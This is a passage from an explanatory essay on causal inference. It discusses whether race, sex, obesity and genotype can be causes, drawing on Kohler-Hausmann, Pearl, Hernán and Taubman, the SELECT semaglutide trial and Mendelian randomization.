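Legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann thinks most of this debate has been about the wrong problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she accepts that experimenters can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but objects that there is no effect of race alone for them to measure.

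Kohler-Hausmann holds the constructivist theory that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation and segregation rather than from biology. On this theory, race affects what other facts about a person mean. Suppose two résumés list the same high school diploma. Because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may take the diploma as evidence of a worse education if the applicant seems to be Black. An experimenter could name a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but employers might then make other assumptions about the Black applicant. The experimenter can make the credentials look the same, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that no way of presenting them is neutral between races.

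In a 1984 television sketch, Eddie Murphy, the comedian named in Kohler-Hausmann's title, puts on white make-up and goes to buy a newspaper, which the shopkeeper gives him for free. She agrees that he would have had to pay without the make-up, but she doesn't think this is what makes the shopkeeper's behavior discrimination. A shopkeeper might also charge only people with freckles, which would be odd but not wrong in the same way. To see the difference, we need to know what being Black or white means in that society and have a view about how people ought to treat each other.

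She still thinks the résumé experiments are good evidence of discrimination because nearly everyone agrees that people with those credentials ought to get the same response whatever their race, not because the experiments isolate race from everything else.

Weinberger replies using the example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else has to step off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the point, because people step aside for Royals, not for capes. Weinberger agrees that dressing a commoner as a Royal wouldn't explain why the society has Royals, but it would be a good test of whether commoners get worse treatment on the pavement. And if a person would have received the same treatment had she been of another race, that would seriously undermine her claim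 that someone discriminated against her.

Weinberger's reply seems right about the capes. A theory of why discrimination is wrong doesn't remove the need to find out whether it happened. But Kohler-Hausmann's argument limits what a researcher can infer. The 50% difference in callbacks is the effect of changing names on résumés with those particular schools and jobs, and different credentials might have produced a different number.

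With the philosopher Lily Hu, she has given the objection a more technical form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, examine a model of university admissions with two equations:

- Department = f(Sex)
- Admission = g(Sex, Department)

Pearl's method requires modularity, which means that we can change one variable without altering the equations for the others. But suppose that being a woman, as a social category, partly consists in facts such as which subjects people expect women to study. Then the link between sex and department isn't causal, and we can't change one without changing the other, just as we can't change an object from red to blue without changing its shade.

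Moving to perceptions may not avoid this problem. *What is perceived when race is perceived*, a later paper by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, argues that perceiving a person's race is often bound up with perceiving other things that matter to the decision. An employer doesn't necessarily notice that an applicant is Black and then assess her diploma separately.

### Withholding judgment

In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert (2024) takes no side on whether race is a cause. He argues that researchers usually lack the evidence to tell.

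One is a lack of overlap. To separate the effect of race from the effect of wealth, a researcher has to compare people of different races who are equally wealthy. Statisticians call the requirement positivity: at each level of the other factors, X, there must be some people in each group, A, or

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

Slavery violated this condition completely, since no enslaved person held a privileged position. It may still fail today in very segregated places, or hold for so few people that the comparison is unreliable. Tolbert concludes that reducing inequality would make it easier to study.

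The other reason is that a racial category can combine people with very different histories. In the United States, "Black" includes both recent Nigerian immigrants, who are often highly educated, and descendants of enslaved people. Any single figure for the effect of being Black on income would depend on how many people from each group a study included.

One objection is that wealth is largely a result of race, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race shouldn't hold wealth fixed. Tolbert replies that, on some constructivist theories, poverty also helps to create racial categories. That may be true of a society over several generations, but it is harder to see how one applicant's income could have determined her race.

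Tolbert's doubts matter most for studies that only observe people. In the résumé experiments, random assignment guarantees overlap, because every set of credentials could have received either kind of name. A researcher could accept his argument about income and still believe that employers discriminate.

### Race and its parts in separate models

Mossé and colleagues try to answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann without giving up the idea that race is socially constructed. They attribute the difficulty to the assumption that race and the features that constitute it must appear in the same causal model.

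They begin with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we could say that it does so because the object is crimson or because the object is red. Both are true, at different levels of detail. A problem arises only if we put "red" and "crimson" into one model and try to change the first while holding the second fixed. So they use two models and an alignment, a rule for translating between them, which maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

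The translation has to be causally consistent, which means that two procedures must give the same answer. In the first, we change crimson to cyan, see what the bird does and then describe the result in terms of red and blue. In the second, we describe the colours as red and blue first, and then change red to blue. The procedures agree for this bird, but they wouldn't for one that pecked at crimson and ignored scarlet, because the effect of changing red to blue would depend on the shade of red.

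Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way, as a high-level description of facts about a person's appearance, ancestry and social position, perhaps including her name. To change her race in the model is to change some of those facts so that the high-level description changes too. A résumé experiment measures the effect of race if

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

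where the two résumés differ only in the name. We can't change race without changing any of its parts, but this is no longer a problem, any more than it is a problem that we can't change red without changing crimson.

The equation may not hold, as Mossé and colleagues accept. An experimenter could also suggest a different race by replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If this lowered the callback rate by six percentage points, while replacing Greg with Jamal lowered it by three, there would be no single effect of race, and researchers would have to decide how to combine the two figures. A résumé with an unusual mix of name and credentials might also describe very few real people. Whether race is a useful way to group the underlying facts is therefore largely an empirical question.

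They also object that, to keep race separate from its signals, Weinberger would have to count a person's university, income and neighbourhood as signals too. They think this leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view constructivists like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Their own framework can represent either view of race, but it can't be used to decide which is correct. It does show that a socially constructed attribute can be a cause, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann need a further argument to show that race isn't one.

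### The "but-for" test

American courts have to decide whether an employee's sex caused an employer's decision, even though philosophers disagree about whether sex can be a cause. Title VII, the part of federal civil rights law that covers employment, forbids employers to take certain actions "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read this as a but-for test, under which sex is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for the employee's sex. The Court said that to apply this test, we should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

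The case concerned a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority of the judges compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and thought sex had made no difference. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed his attraction to men, while the dissenters held fixed his attraction to people of his own sex.

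Mossé and colleagues observe that the facts about the employee and his employer don't determine which comparison is right. Judges have to decide what the law against sex discrimination is meant to protect. Kohler-Hausmann's example of a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts raises the same difficulty. An employer who hired only the woman would have treated two people in the same clothes differently, but a skirt means something different on a man, and people disagree about whether employers should be free to care about that difference.

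A true counterfactual doesn't always settle whether anyone acted wrongly. Kohler-Hausmann cites an expert's estimate from a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. A male Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would, by this estimate, have had a more than 36% chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than 95% if it had treated him as African-American. People who accepted these figures could still disagree about whether the policy was unfair.

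Computer scientists face the same choices when they test algorithms for discrimination. Some of their tests check whether a program would have made a different decision if the applicant's race or sex had been different. Many of these tests count only some of the routes by which race or sex could affect the decision. A university might let a program consider which department a woman applies to, but not her sex directly. This is reasonable if women choose their departments freely. But if schools have steered them away from engineering, the university might count the route through departments as discrimination too.

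## Obesity and death: causes that can be changed in many ways

Diet, exercise, surgery, drugs and illness can all change a person's weight, whereas it is hard to say what would count as changing only a job applicant's sex. Obesity also passes Holland's test, since a heavy person could have been lighter. But it is still a difficult case for anyone who thinks causes are things people can change, because two people who lose the same amount of weight in different ways may not benefit equally.

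Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, used this difficulty to criticise a large body of research in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Researchers had compared death rates among people with different body mass indexes (BMI), calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. Many researchers estimated that obesity strongly affects mortality. Hernán and Taubman objected that the researchers hadn't specified how anyone's BMI would be changed, so it wasn't clear what effect they had estimated.

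### One weight, three death rates

Suppose that 10% of people with a BMI of 35 die within ten years (an invented figure). They could all get down to a BMI of 25 by exercising, eating less, or having liposuction.

| How they reach a BMI of 25 | Deaths within ten years | Deaths prevented per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 6% | 4 |
| Diet | 8% | 2 |
| Liposuction | 10% | 0 |

In this example, the question of how many deaths a BMI of 25 would prevent has no single answer. Hernán and Taubman concluded that a person's outcome at a given BMI is too vague a concept for estimating an effect.

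Their argument rests on the consistency assumption, which connects potential outcomes to data. If person i actually has exposure x, her observed outcome is her potential outcome under x:

Yₓ(i) = Y(i) whenever X(i) = x

Researchers depend on this equation, which looks like a truism, whenever they use people with a BMI of 25 to learn what would happen to others at that BMI. It requires Yₓ(i) to have a single definite value. Suppose Ann would survive the decade if she reached a BMI of 25 by exercising, but not if she reached it by liposuction. Then "Ann's outcome at a BMI of 25" doesn't specify either result, so the left-hand side of the equation has no definite value.

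A study can still estimate how many deaths a lower BMI prevents. Suppose that in one town, 50% of the people with a BMI of 25 reached it by exercise, 40% by diet and 10% by liposuction, and that they are otherwise like the people with a BMI of 35. Their death rate is 0.5 × 6% + 0.4 × 8% + 0.1 × 10% = 7.2%, so the lower BMI seems to prevent 2.8 deaths per 100 people. In another town, where the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, the death rate is 8%, and the lower BMI seems to prevent only two deaths per 100 people.

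Neither study contains a mistake, and neither town has a confounder. VanderWeele (2018) explains in an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* that, under certain assumptions, an estimate like this averages the effects of the different versions of an exposure, weighted by how common each version is. But a doctor in the first town who put all her patients on a diet would prevent two deaths per 100, not 2.8. Researchers also seldom know how the people in their data came to be the weight they are, which makes the average harder to interpret.

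Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo hates Freakonomics* (2008) quotes a similar argument that the economist John DiNardo made in 2007. Some people who took the weight-loss drug Redux developed heart problems, and nobody blamed the problems on being thinner. DiNardo thought it made more sense to discuss the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than "the effect of obesity".

### Side effects and ingredients

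The death rates in the table could differ because the methods have side effects. Exercise may strengthen the heart even in people who lose no weight. If so, exercise violates Woodward's condition M2, because it affects death other than through weight. An interventionist would instead look for a way to change weight that lacks such side effects. If side effects explained all the differences in the table, weight could still have a single effect of its own on death, which might be zero.

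But the rates could also differ because people with a BMI of 25 can have different amounts of muscle and different kinds of fat. Liposuction, for example, removes fat from under the skin but leaves the fat around the internal organs, which seems to be more dangerous. If that is why the rates differ, removing side effects wouldn't produce a single answer.

Total cholesterol has the same problem in a simpler form. Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. LDL particles contribute to the deposits that block arteries, while HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from the arteries. Suppose the total is the sum of the two, and that each extra unit of LDL adds 2 points to a patient's risk score while each extra unit of HDL subtracts 1. If her total rises by one unit, her score goes up by 2 points if the rise came from LDL and down by 1 if it came from HDL. If her LDL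 rose by two units and her HDL fell by one, her total is again one unit higher, but her score goes up by 5.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, state the problem generally. Let A be an aggregate of k components and Y the outcome:

- A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ
- Y = β₁A₁ + … + βₖAₖ + other causes

The α's say how much each component counts towards the total, and the β's are the effects of the components on the outcome. The equation for A is true by definition, so no experiment can break it. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, give the comparison of a right-angled triangle, whose short sides don't cause the length of the long one. To raise A by one unit, someone has to change the components by amounts d₁ to dₖ such that α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ = 1. The effect on the outcome is then

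β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ

In the cholesterol example, both α's are 1 and the β's are 2 and −1, so the effect can be any number, depending on the d's. The effect is the same for every choice of d's only if the β's are proportional to the α's. For a simple sum, this means that every component must have the same effect per unit.

Tsao and colleagues think this condition rarely holds. Their examples include national income, calories and years of education. A year spent studying one subject, for instance, may raise a person's pay more than a year spent on another. They conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some way of dividing the change among its components. The problem also affects natural experiments. A gene that raises BMI changes muscle and the various kinds of fat in particular proportions, which may differ from those a diet produces.

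### Should epidemiologists study causes or interventions?

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, objected to the demand for well-defined interventions on several grounds. They thought it would lead epidemiologists to study interventions instead of the causes of disease. A person can develop or lose obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol in many ways, and epidemiologists have long studied all three as causes, with success.

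They also believed that the people making this demand were in practice interested only in interventions humans can carry out. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. Inherited mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, seem to be a parallel case, since nobody can yet remove them. If researchers had refused to call cholesterol a cause until they could control it, they would have had less reason to look for a drug to do so.

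Another objection is that the supposedly well-defined interventions are as vague as obesity. Hernán and Taubman had suggested studying an hour of strenuous exercise a day. But someone could spend that hour running, cycling, boxing or playing rugby, with different results. If we specify running, we still have to ask whether sprinting has the same effect as running longer distances, and then whether sprinting 100 metres has the same effect as sprinting 200. Vandenbroucke and colleagues argue that a researcher would have to answer an endless series of such questions before she could ask a well-defined one.

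This argument shows that nobody can specify an intervention completely, but it doesn't show that all specifications are equally good. A researcher can stop adding detail when it no longer changes the outcome much. If runners and cyclists die at the same rate, she can safely group them.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues give an example of this themselves. High blood pressure can originate in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and doctors treat it with drugs that work in different ways. Patients generally benefit from lower blood pressure whichever drug they take. So we can talk about the effect of blood pressure without naming a drug, but only because experience has shown that the choice of drug usually matters little. Experience might have shown the same for weight, but Hernán and Taubman complained that researchers had assumed it instead.

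Vandenbroucke and colleagues also feared that epidemiologists would come to value a study only as far as it resembled a randomised trial. The case against smoking depended partly on evidence that looks nothing like a trial. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades. Fisher's genetic explanation couldn't account for this, because genes don't spread that fast. A rising trend is weak evidence by itself, since many things change over a few decades, but this one ruled out the main rival explanation.

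VanderWeele, Hernán and two co-authors replied in a letter that an intervention need only be well defined, even if humans can't carry it out. In their *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed this but thought it left the word "intervention" without a clear meaning. If an intervention is just an imagined adjustment to a variable, they saw no reason why researchers could imagine adjusting people's exercise habits but not their obesity, since neither adjustment guarantees a single outcome.

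Broadbent and colleagues also quoted Hernán and Taubman's statement that causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed" without well-defined interventions. Taken literally, this implies that obesity has no effect on mortality to measure. Broadbent and colleagues attributed a milder view to the letter, that obesity may well be a cause but statisticians have concentrated on causes that are easier to handle. They found this view close to their own. They wanted researchers to use different concepts of cause for different purposes, and suggested that books called *Causal Inference* should have narrower titles.

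### What makes an intervention well defined?

Under a definition VanderWeele offered two years later, an imagined change that sets X to x is well defined for an outcome Y if it settles Y for everyone in the population. Once a person's X is x, natural laws and the condition of everything else in the world must allow her only one value of Y, or only one set of probabilities for its values.

A gene variant does well by this standard because we can easily imagine someone inheriting a different variant with everything else the same. A town's temperature does badly because, for it to be 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, air pressure and temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to be different, and they could differ in many ways.

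VanderWeele thinks human actions often make good interventions because they seem free enough that we can imagine changing one and nothing else. Ramsey and Price gave a similar reason for starting from an agent's point of view. But in VanderWeele's view, a good intervention doesn't have to be a human action. Inheriting a different gene is a clear change, even though nobody can choose their genes. Being a human action is also not enough. Anyone can take a pill, but "taking the pill" is ambiguous if it works better in the morning than in the evening.

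His definition also makes the ambiguity depend on the outcome, as Woodward's definition of an intervention does. Two ways of taking a drug might lead to slightly different blood pressures, both below 130. The instruction to take the drug is then ambiguous if we want to predict the exact pressure, but not if we only want to know whether it will be below 130.

The statisticians Rhian Daniel, Bianca De Stavola and Stijn Vansteelandt defended the potential outcomes approach in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*. As with race, they distinguish between being a cause and having an effect of a particular size, and they think epidemiologists need to know whether an effect is large enough to matter. Someone who says that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year implies that there would be 100,000 fewer deaths if nobody were obese. To evaluate that claim, we need to know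 whether people are supposed to have lost fat from their waists or their hips, since the effects on the heart seem to differ.

They also agree that interventions don't have to be feasible. For example, researchers have estimated how many deaths in intensive care would not have happened if no patient had caught an infection in hospital. The estimate shows how harmful the infections are, even though nobody knows how to prevent them all and any measure that did would probably change other things too. It requires only what Daniel and her co-authors call a non-invasive intervention, one that would make no difference to patients who already have the value it sets. In this case, an imaginary procedure that prevents infection would have to leave uninfected patients as they are.

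This seems to settle much of the dispute. BMI can affect health even if no single figure measures the effect, and researchers who want a figure have to specify more precisely which change they mean. This position is harder to reconcile with the claim that the effect of obesity "cannot be defined", which is the claim Pearl criticized.

### A change that only nature could make

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that Hernán and Taubman confused a state with the means of producing it. Diets and exercise affect mortality differently because they have side effects, but that doesn't make the effect of obesity itself ambiguous. He takes do(obesity = x) to be the smallest change that would give a person obesity level x, and imagines "Lady Nature" adding 1% to the fat in a certain muscle without changing the person's diet. This is a setting intervention, like moving the Moon in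 a calculation.

Pearl holds that consistency is a theorem, not an assumption that could turn out to be false. If someone already has obesity level x, supposing that she has it changes nothing, so her outcome would be the one she actually has. He believes Rubin needed to assume consistency only because Rubin treated every x as a treatment, which may have side effects, rather than as a state.

He gives two examples of states whose effects people discuss without saying how the states came about. Drivers talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the smoothness of the ride, even though nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. Doctors measure blood pressure because they think it affects the body, although by Hernán and Taubman's standard it would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

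Pearl would treat VanderWeele's town the same way. He would hold the wind, the air pressure and the neighbouring towns at their present values, change only the temperature and work out what follows. VanderWeele thought his definition was roughly compatible with the do-operator, but Pearl considers the worry about the town a major departure from the do-operator.

Pearl's reply handles side effects well, but it doesn't solve the problem of ingredients. He accepts that BMI is a crude measure and says that obesity should ideally be represented by a list of many factors. For cholesterol, that would mean specifying both LDL and HDL. Each pair of values would then have a single effect, but a given total still wouldn't, because different pairs can add up to it. Hernán and Taubman were criticising studies of BMI, which is more like the total. Tyre pressure can be treated as a cause in its own right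 because the ride depends on the pressure and hardly at all on which molecules are striking the rubber. Whether BMI affects mortality in the same way is an empirical question, and the evidence that fat is more harmful in some parts of the body than in others suggests that it doesn't.

### What use is an effect nobody can produce?

Even if do(x) has a clear meaning, someone might ask why a change that only nature could make matters to us. Pearl answers in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019) that knowing the effect of such a change can help people choose among the changes they can make.

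Suppose a diet affects life expectancy only by lowering LDL cholesterol, nothing confounds the relationships, and all the effects are linear. If the diet lowers LDL by a units, and each unit less adds b years of life, then

effect of the diet = a × b

Nobody can set LDL directly, so b is the effect of a change that no one can make. But suppose researchers learn from one diet that b is 0.02 years of life per unit of LDL lowered. If a new diet lowers LDL by 25 units, they can predict that it will add 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 years of life without waiting decades to count deaths. If b were zero, they would know that a diet of this kind could not help, however much it lowered LDL. If people on the new diet gained two years, researchers could conclude that most of the benefit came from side effects.

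Pearl gives a similar reason for studying the effect of smoking and not just the effect of cigarette advertising. People's responses to advertisements vary across cultures, while the effect of smoke on the lungs is much more stable. Researchers who know how smoke affects the lungs can use that knowledge to judge many different policies.

Sometimes the effect of a change nobody can make is only a step in a calculation. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and an unknown factor influences both smoking and cancer but not tar. Researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar directly from the data. To estimate the effect of tar on cancer, they compare people with different amounts of tar, separately among smokers and non-smokers, and average the results, weighted by the proportion of people in each group. Combining the two estimates gives the effect of smoking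 on cancer. The calculation uses do(tar), which represents setting the amount of tar in people's lungs, but nobody has to do this. Pearl compares it with using imaginary numbers to prove something about real numbers.

Such claims can also be tested indirectly. If researchers could assign smoking at random, they could compare its measured effect with the figure they had calculated by way of tar. If the two differed, something in the model would be wrong, possibly its estimate of tar's effect.

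In the 2018 paper, Pearl applies this reasoning to a salesman who offers a miracle drug that reduces obesity. He says that if we know obesity has no effect on anything we care about, we should tell the salesman to "go fly a kite". This is good advice only if the drug has no other benefit. The formula a × b similarly assumed that the diet could lengthen life only by reducing obesity. Recent evidence about a real weight-loss drug shows how much this assumption matters.

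### Semaglutide and the heart

Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1. Doctors first used drugs of this type for diabetes, and people who take them often lose a lot of weight. The SELECT trial tested whether semaglutide protects the heart (Lincoff, 2023). It enrolled 17,604 patients aged 45 or over, with a BMI of at least 27 and existing cardiovascular disease but no diabetes, in 41 countries. The trial randomly assigned each patient to a weekly injection of semaglutide or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which.

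After two years, patients on semaglutide had lost an average of 9.4% of their weight, compared with 0.9% on the placebo. Over an average of 40 months, 6.5% of the semaglutide group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 8.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.80, so the drug lowered the rate by 20%. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.81, but this result is less secure because the difference in cardiovascular deaths alone fell short of the threshold the researchers had set for formally testing deaths from any cause.

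The trial intervened on semaglutide, not on weight, and the drug may also affect inflammation, blood pressure and the lining of the arteries. Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025), in *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements*, therefore reanalysed the data to estimate how much of the benefit came from losing weight. They began by grouping patients by weight change over the first 20 weeks. In the table, "events" are heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths after week 20, per 100 patients per year.

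| Weight change by week 20 | Events, semaglutide | Events, placebo | Deaths from any cause, semaglutide | Deaths from any cause, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost 5% or more | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Lost less than 5% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Gained weight | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The top row looks like a real case of Hernán and Taubman's problem. Patients in both groups lost at least 5% of their weight, but those on the placebo died at almost twice the rate. Deanfield and colleagues suspect that some of the placebo patients lost weight because of illnesses that also put their hearts at risk. If so, illness was a confounder, and an interventionist can say that the top row doesn't measure the effect of weight loss. Anyone who used the placebo patients to predict a diet's effect might wrongly conclude that losing weight is dangerous.

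Patients on semaglutide had events at the same rate whether they lost more than 5% of their weight or less. The benefit also appeared early. In the first 20 weeks, while most patients were still working up to the full dose, the semaglutide group had 52 events and the placebo group had 90. Over two years, patients on the drug who lost the most weight had the fewest events, but that comparison includes events that happened before some of the weight loss.

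Deanfield and colleagues then adjusted the hazard ratio for each patient's weight as it changed during the trial. If weight loss had accounted for all of the benefit, the adjusted ratio should have been about 1, but it was 0.81, almost the same as before. When they adjusted for waist measurement instead, the ratio rose to 0.86, so they estimated that a smaller waist accounted for about 33% of the benefit.

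These estimates are much less reliable than the main result. The researchers randomized who got semaglutide, but not who lost weight on it, so patients who lost more may have differed from the others in ways that affected their hearts. Deanfield and colleagues say that such an analysis can't prove causation, and that waist size might only be a marker of whatever protected these patients. Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, funded the trial and employs some of the researchers.

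Other evidence suggests that the drug works partly in ways other than weight loss. In a comment on the study published by the Science Media Centre, an expert concluded that drugs of this type probably have direct effects that slow the build-up of plaque in arteries, but also thought that weight loss helps with many other conditions and might protect the heart over a longer period. The role of weight loss also depends on the outcome being measured. In an earlier trial of semaglutide for a type of heart failure closely linked to obesity, patients who lost more weight had greater improvements in their symptoms and ability to exercise.

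The main result supports Hernán and Taubman's practical advice. "Semaglutide lowers the rate of these events by 20% in patients like these" is a clear and useful statement, whereas "losing 9% of your weight lowers it by 20%" may well be false. The result also shows the danger of Pearl's advice about the salesman. Someone who turned down semaglutide because they had learned that weight has no effect on heart attacks would have given up a drug that prevents them.

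But the effect of weight still matters. Most rules about who can have these drugs depend on BMI, and a doctor might be tempted to stop semaglutide for a patient who doesn't lose weight. Whether either policy makes sense depends on how much of the drug's benefit comes from weight loss. To find out, we would have to ask what would happen if we changed a patient's weight and left the drug's other effects alone. Nobody can do that, and Pearl defends the do-operator for questions of this sort.

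The answer also depends on which measure of obesity we use. Weight loss seems to account for almost none of the benefit and a smaller waist for about a third, although the two usually occur together. Neither weight nor waist size directly measures the fat around the internal organs, so both figures could be misleading if that fat does most of the harm. To find out, researchers would need a more selective intervention than semaglutide, one that changes that fat and little else.

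## Genotype and disease: chance at conception in place of an experimenter

Some gene variants have more selective effects than most drugs. A few percent of people inherit a version of the gene PCSK9 that keeps their LDL cholesterol low for life and seems to do little else. Because chance at conception determines who inherits it, researchers can compare people with and without it much as they would compare the two groups in a trial.

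Researchers make such comparisons either to learn whether the variant itself causes or prevents a disease, or to treat inheriting it as an intervention on something else, such as cholesterol. In Woodward's notation, the variant is X for the first purpose and I for the second, and it may suit only one of them. For example, a variant that lowered cholesterol and also strengthened the heart directly would prevent heart attacks, but it would be poor evidence of what lowering cholesterol does.

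### A coin toss in every egg and sperm

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it leaves each of them with only one copy. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* gives the probability that a parent passes on a variant. If Z is the number of copies the parent has, the probability is:

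- 0 if Z = 0
- 1/2 if Z = 1
- 1 if Z = 2

Only a parent with exactly one copy of the variant provides anything like an experiment. A parent with two copies always passes one on, so the child provides no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. For a parent with one copy, the chance of passing it on can differ from 1/2, for example if sperm with one version fertilise eggs more often, but researchers have estimated the difference at less than 0.0007 for any single position in the human genome.

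Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair. That alone allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different eggs or sperm, and about 70 trillion different children for one couple. The two chromosomes in a pair also swap segments before they separate, which makes many more combinations possible. *Mendelian Randomization analysis of the causal effect of adiposity on hospital costs* quotes a 1951 remark by Ronald Fisher, who did much to bring random assignment into experiments, that the genotypes possible from one mating are "beautifully randomised by the meiotic process".

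Woodward's conditions don't mention people, so this toss can count as an intervention on the child's genotype. Once we hold the parents' genotypes fixed, the toss alone determines which copy the child gets (M1), and her parents' income and habits have no influence on its result (M3). In *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, Berzuini and Dawid (2018) similarly let "some external agent or process" set a cause, and use gene variants as an example. An agency theorist can accept the evidence too, but has to say it matters because it gives the answer a free agent would get by choosing the child's genes.

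Chance at conception also bears on Holland's worry about attributes. Madole and Harden (2023), in *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, argue that genotype passes his test, because the child could have received a different genotype from the same parents. Chance determines a child's sex in a similar way, since about half of sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y. Holland could still insist that a girl could not have been a boy, but it is much harder to insist that a child with one version of PCSK9 could not have inherited the other.

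### Something in the refrigerator

Ross, Kendler and Woodward (2023), in *Polygene risk scores and randomized experiments*, imagine an impossible (today) and immoral experiment to show what it would take to prove that a variant causes a trait. Scientists randomly divide a large set of newly fertilised eggs into two equal groups. They write the letter A at one position in the DNA of one group and C at the same position in the other. If the children grow up in the same conditions, any difference in how often the trait appears is the average effect of having A rather than C.

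But meiosis passes on DNA in long segments, so a child who gets the A usually gets whatever lies near it as well. Madole and Harden compare this to cutting a shuffled pack of cards, where two cards that started next to each other often end up in the same half. The toss violates M4 because it changes other possible causes of the trait along with the one we are studying.

This matters for genome-wide association studies, in which geneticists check millions of positions for variants that are more common in people with a trait. Most of the variants they find probably just lie near causal variants. Madole and Harden suggest treating the whole segment of DNA as the cause. Ross and colleagues think this is like saying that something in the refrigerator is causing a smell, which is true but not very informative.

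For some diseases, geneticists have identified a specific genetic cause. Two faulty copies of the gene CFTR cause cystic fibrosis in nearly any environment, by a mechanism that biologists understand. Few philosophers or geneticists would deny that this genotype is a cause.

### From variants to cholesterol

Using a genetic variant as an intervention on something else is called Mendelian randomization. The epidemiologists George Davey Smith and Shah Ebrahim set out the method at length in 2003. It rests on three assumptions, each of which resembles one of Woodward's conditions. Brumpton, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) call them relevance, independence and exclusion in *Avoiding dynastic, assortative mating, and population stratification biases in Mendelian randomization*.

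| Assumption | What it requires in the case of cholesterol | Nearest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | People with the variant have different cholesterol | M1, but weaker |
| Independence | Nothing causes both the variant and heart disease | M3 |
| Exclusion | The variant is linked to heart disease only through cholesterol | M2 |

M4 has no row of its own, but a neighbouring variant that damaged the heart would violate both M4 and the exclusion assumption. Relevance is weaker than M1 because the variant doesn't stop other causes from affecting cholesterol. A person who inherits it still has higher cholesterol if she eats a lot of saturated fat. The variant only shifts her level, so it is a soft intervention, like the coin that added one unit to a doctor's usual dose.

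Suppose, with invented numbers, that a variant lowers cholesterol by 0.4 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.2. (The odds are the probability of getting the disease divided by the probability of not getting it, and the log odds are their logarithm.) If the variant affects the heart only through cholesterol, then

effect of variant on disease = effect of variant on cholesterol × effect of cholesterol on disease

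or 0.2 = 0.4 × b. Dividing gives b = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so lowering cholesterol by one unit lowers the log odds by 0.5. For someone with a 10% chance of heart disease, that would reduce the chance to about 6.3%. Pearl multiplied two known effects in the same way to predict what a new diet would do. Here researchers know the product and one of the factors, and work out the other.

The calculation assumes that each unit of cholesterol has the same effect in everyone, whatever their existing level. In *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023) advise caution about the size of such estimates and point out that many studies need only establish whether there is an effect.

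### How the inference goes wrong

Genes often have more than one effect. If the variant also lowered blood pressure, and this accounted for half of the 0.2, the true effect of cholesterol would be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 per unit, half of what the researchers calculated. The variant would then violate M2, as the pill with a placebo effect does.

The independence assumption can fail because meiosis is random only given the parents' genotypes, and most studies compare people from different families. Burgess and colleagues give the example of variants that let adults digest milk, which vary in frequency with latitude across Europe. Suppose that 60% of northerners and 20% of southerners have a variant that has no effect on the heart, and that 12% of northerners and 6% of southerners get heart disease because of how they live. In a study with equal numbers from each region, 10.5% of people with the variant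 would get heart disease, compared with 8% of the others, because where people's ancestors lived confounds the comparison.

How people choose partners can create a similar problem. If tall people tend to marry well-educated people, their children inherit both variants for height and variants that help at school, and height will seem to improve exam results.

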